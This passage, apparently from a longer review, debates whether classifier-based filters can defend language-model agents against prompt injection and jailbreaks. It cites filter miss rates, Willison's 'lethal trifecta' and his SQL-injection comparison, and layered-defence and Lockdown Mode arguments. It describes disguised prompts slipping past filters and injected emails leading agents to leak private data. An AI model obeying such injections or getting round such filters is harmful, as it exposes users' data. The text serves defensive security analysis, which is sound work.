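Ball and colleagues also tested two older filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of them and ShieldGemma missed 79%. These figures are weak evidence for the theory, because a lack of computing power is unlikely to explain Llama Guard 2's mistakes. It has 8 billion parameters, more than two of the three models it was protecting. When the researchers disguised the prompts so that reading them took extra work, Llama Guard 2 missed between 66% and 88%, which fits the theory better.

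These theorems don't rule out a filter that makes attacks rare or difficult, and developers can still restrict an agent's powers. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls for models that use tools, because such controls can limit the damage from an attack that the system hasn't detected.

### Whether 99% is enough

In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat XSS and SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. Willison (2025) draws on the same comparison to object to filters. He argues that parameterized queries give complete protection when programmers use them correctly, and that if a programmer forgets one, somebody can report the mistake and fixing it restores full protection. If the best defence against SQL injection stopped only 99% of attacks, he adds, nothing that relied on a database would be safe online.

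In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison also applies this standard to products. He says he is deeply suspicious of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

The Economist suggested in September 2025 that AI developers could learn from Victorian engineers, who made their structures stronger than necessary because they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. Responding in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison (2025) agreed that software built on language models needs this tolerance for error, but he rejected it as an approach to security. Extra strength can compensate for poor iron, but an attacker will search a filter for its weakest point.

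Defenders of layered filtering answer that making an attack harder is useful even if the attack remains possible. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) argues that several layers increase the "difficulty, expense, and complexity" of an attack and push attackers towards methods that cost more or are easier to notice. SecurityWeek reports that Google DeepMind got better results by combining specially trained models with a simple warning in the prompt than by using either alone. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which also persist despite many defences. In December 2025, it said the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

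Microsoft draws a comparison with a technique that operating systems use to make memory errors harder to exploit. The system places parts of a program at random addresses, so an attacker may have to guess where they are. Security engineers have accepted this technique for years even though a guess can succeed, which is a fair objection to Willison's rule. But a wrong guess often crashes the program and may alert somebody, while an attacker whose injection fails may lose only the effort of sending an email.

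In practice, Willison and these companies agree on much. Microsoft designs its systems assuming that some injections will succeed. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's network requests so that an injection can't easily send private data to an attacker. Willison welcomed it because it uses ordinary software rules instead of an AI system's judgement.

Willison also accepts that AI-based defences have improved. He thinks auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. In another 2026 post, he described a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant, and every attempt failed. He still wouldn't recommend using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

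The main disagreement is about agents with what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", three properties that closely match those in Meta's Rule of Two. He argues that developers can reliably prevent data theft only by removing one of the three, and that the ability to send information out is usually the easiest to remove. But companies sell agents that keep all three in ordinary use and rely partly on a model or classifier to resist attacks. As Willison points out, OpenAI's decision to offer Lockdown Mode implies that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security says the mode is for people at higher risk, because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

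David C takes a position between these two. An organization may accept the risk that remains after it has limited the agent's powers, but it should do so knowingly, and it shouldn't use the agent if a successful attack would be intolerable.

Making attacks harder is worthwhile if an attack would then take more effort than it is worth to the attacker. That may protect the shop, whose order records aren't very valuable to a skilled attacker. It is less reassuring for a bank or a government department. It also helps less when thousands of companies use the same agent, because an attacker can reuse one successful email against all of them. Willison's standard seems more appropriate for those systems.

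Willison's standard is harder to apply to harmful answers, which he treats as a separate problem. RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes his distinction between moderation, which tries to stop a model from saying bad things, and security, which tries to stop an attack from leaking data or misusing tools. Parameterized queries are a reasonable benchmark for security because they show that a complete fix was possible for a similar problem. Filters that block harmful questions, such as those about nerve agents, have no comparable benchmark.

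Glukhov and colleagues describe a strict alternative in which the model can return only answers that someone has approved in advance. This allowlist would reduce the model to a large lookup table. A developer who wants to offer a scientifically capable model to the public will find it hard to avoid some kind of filter.
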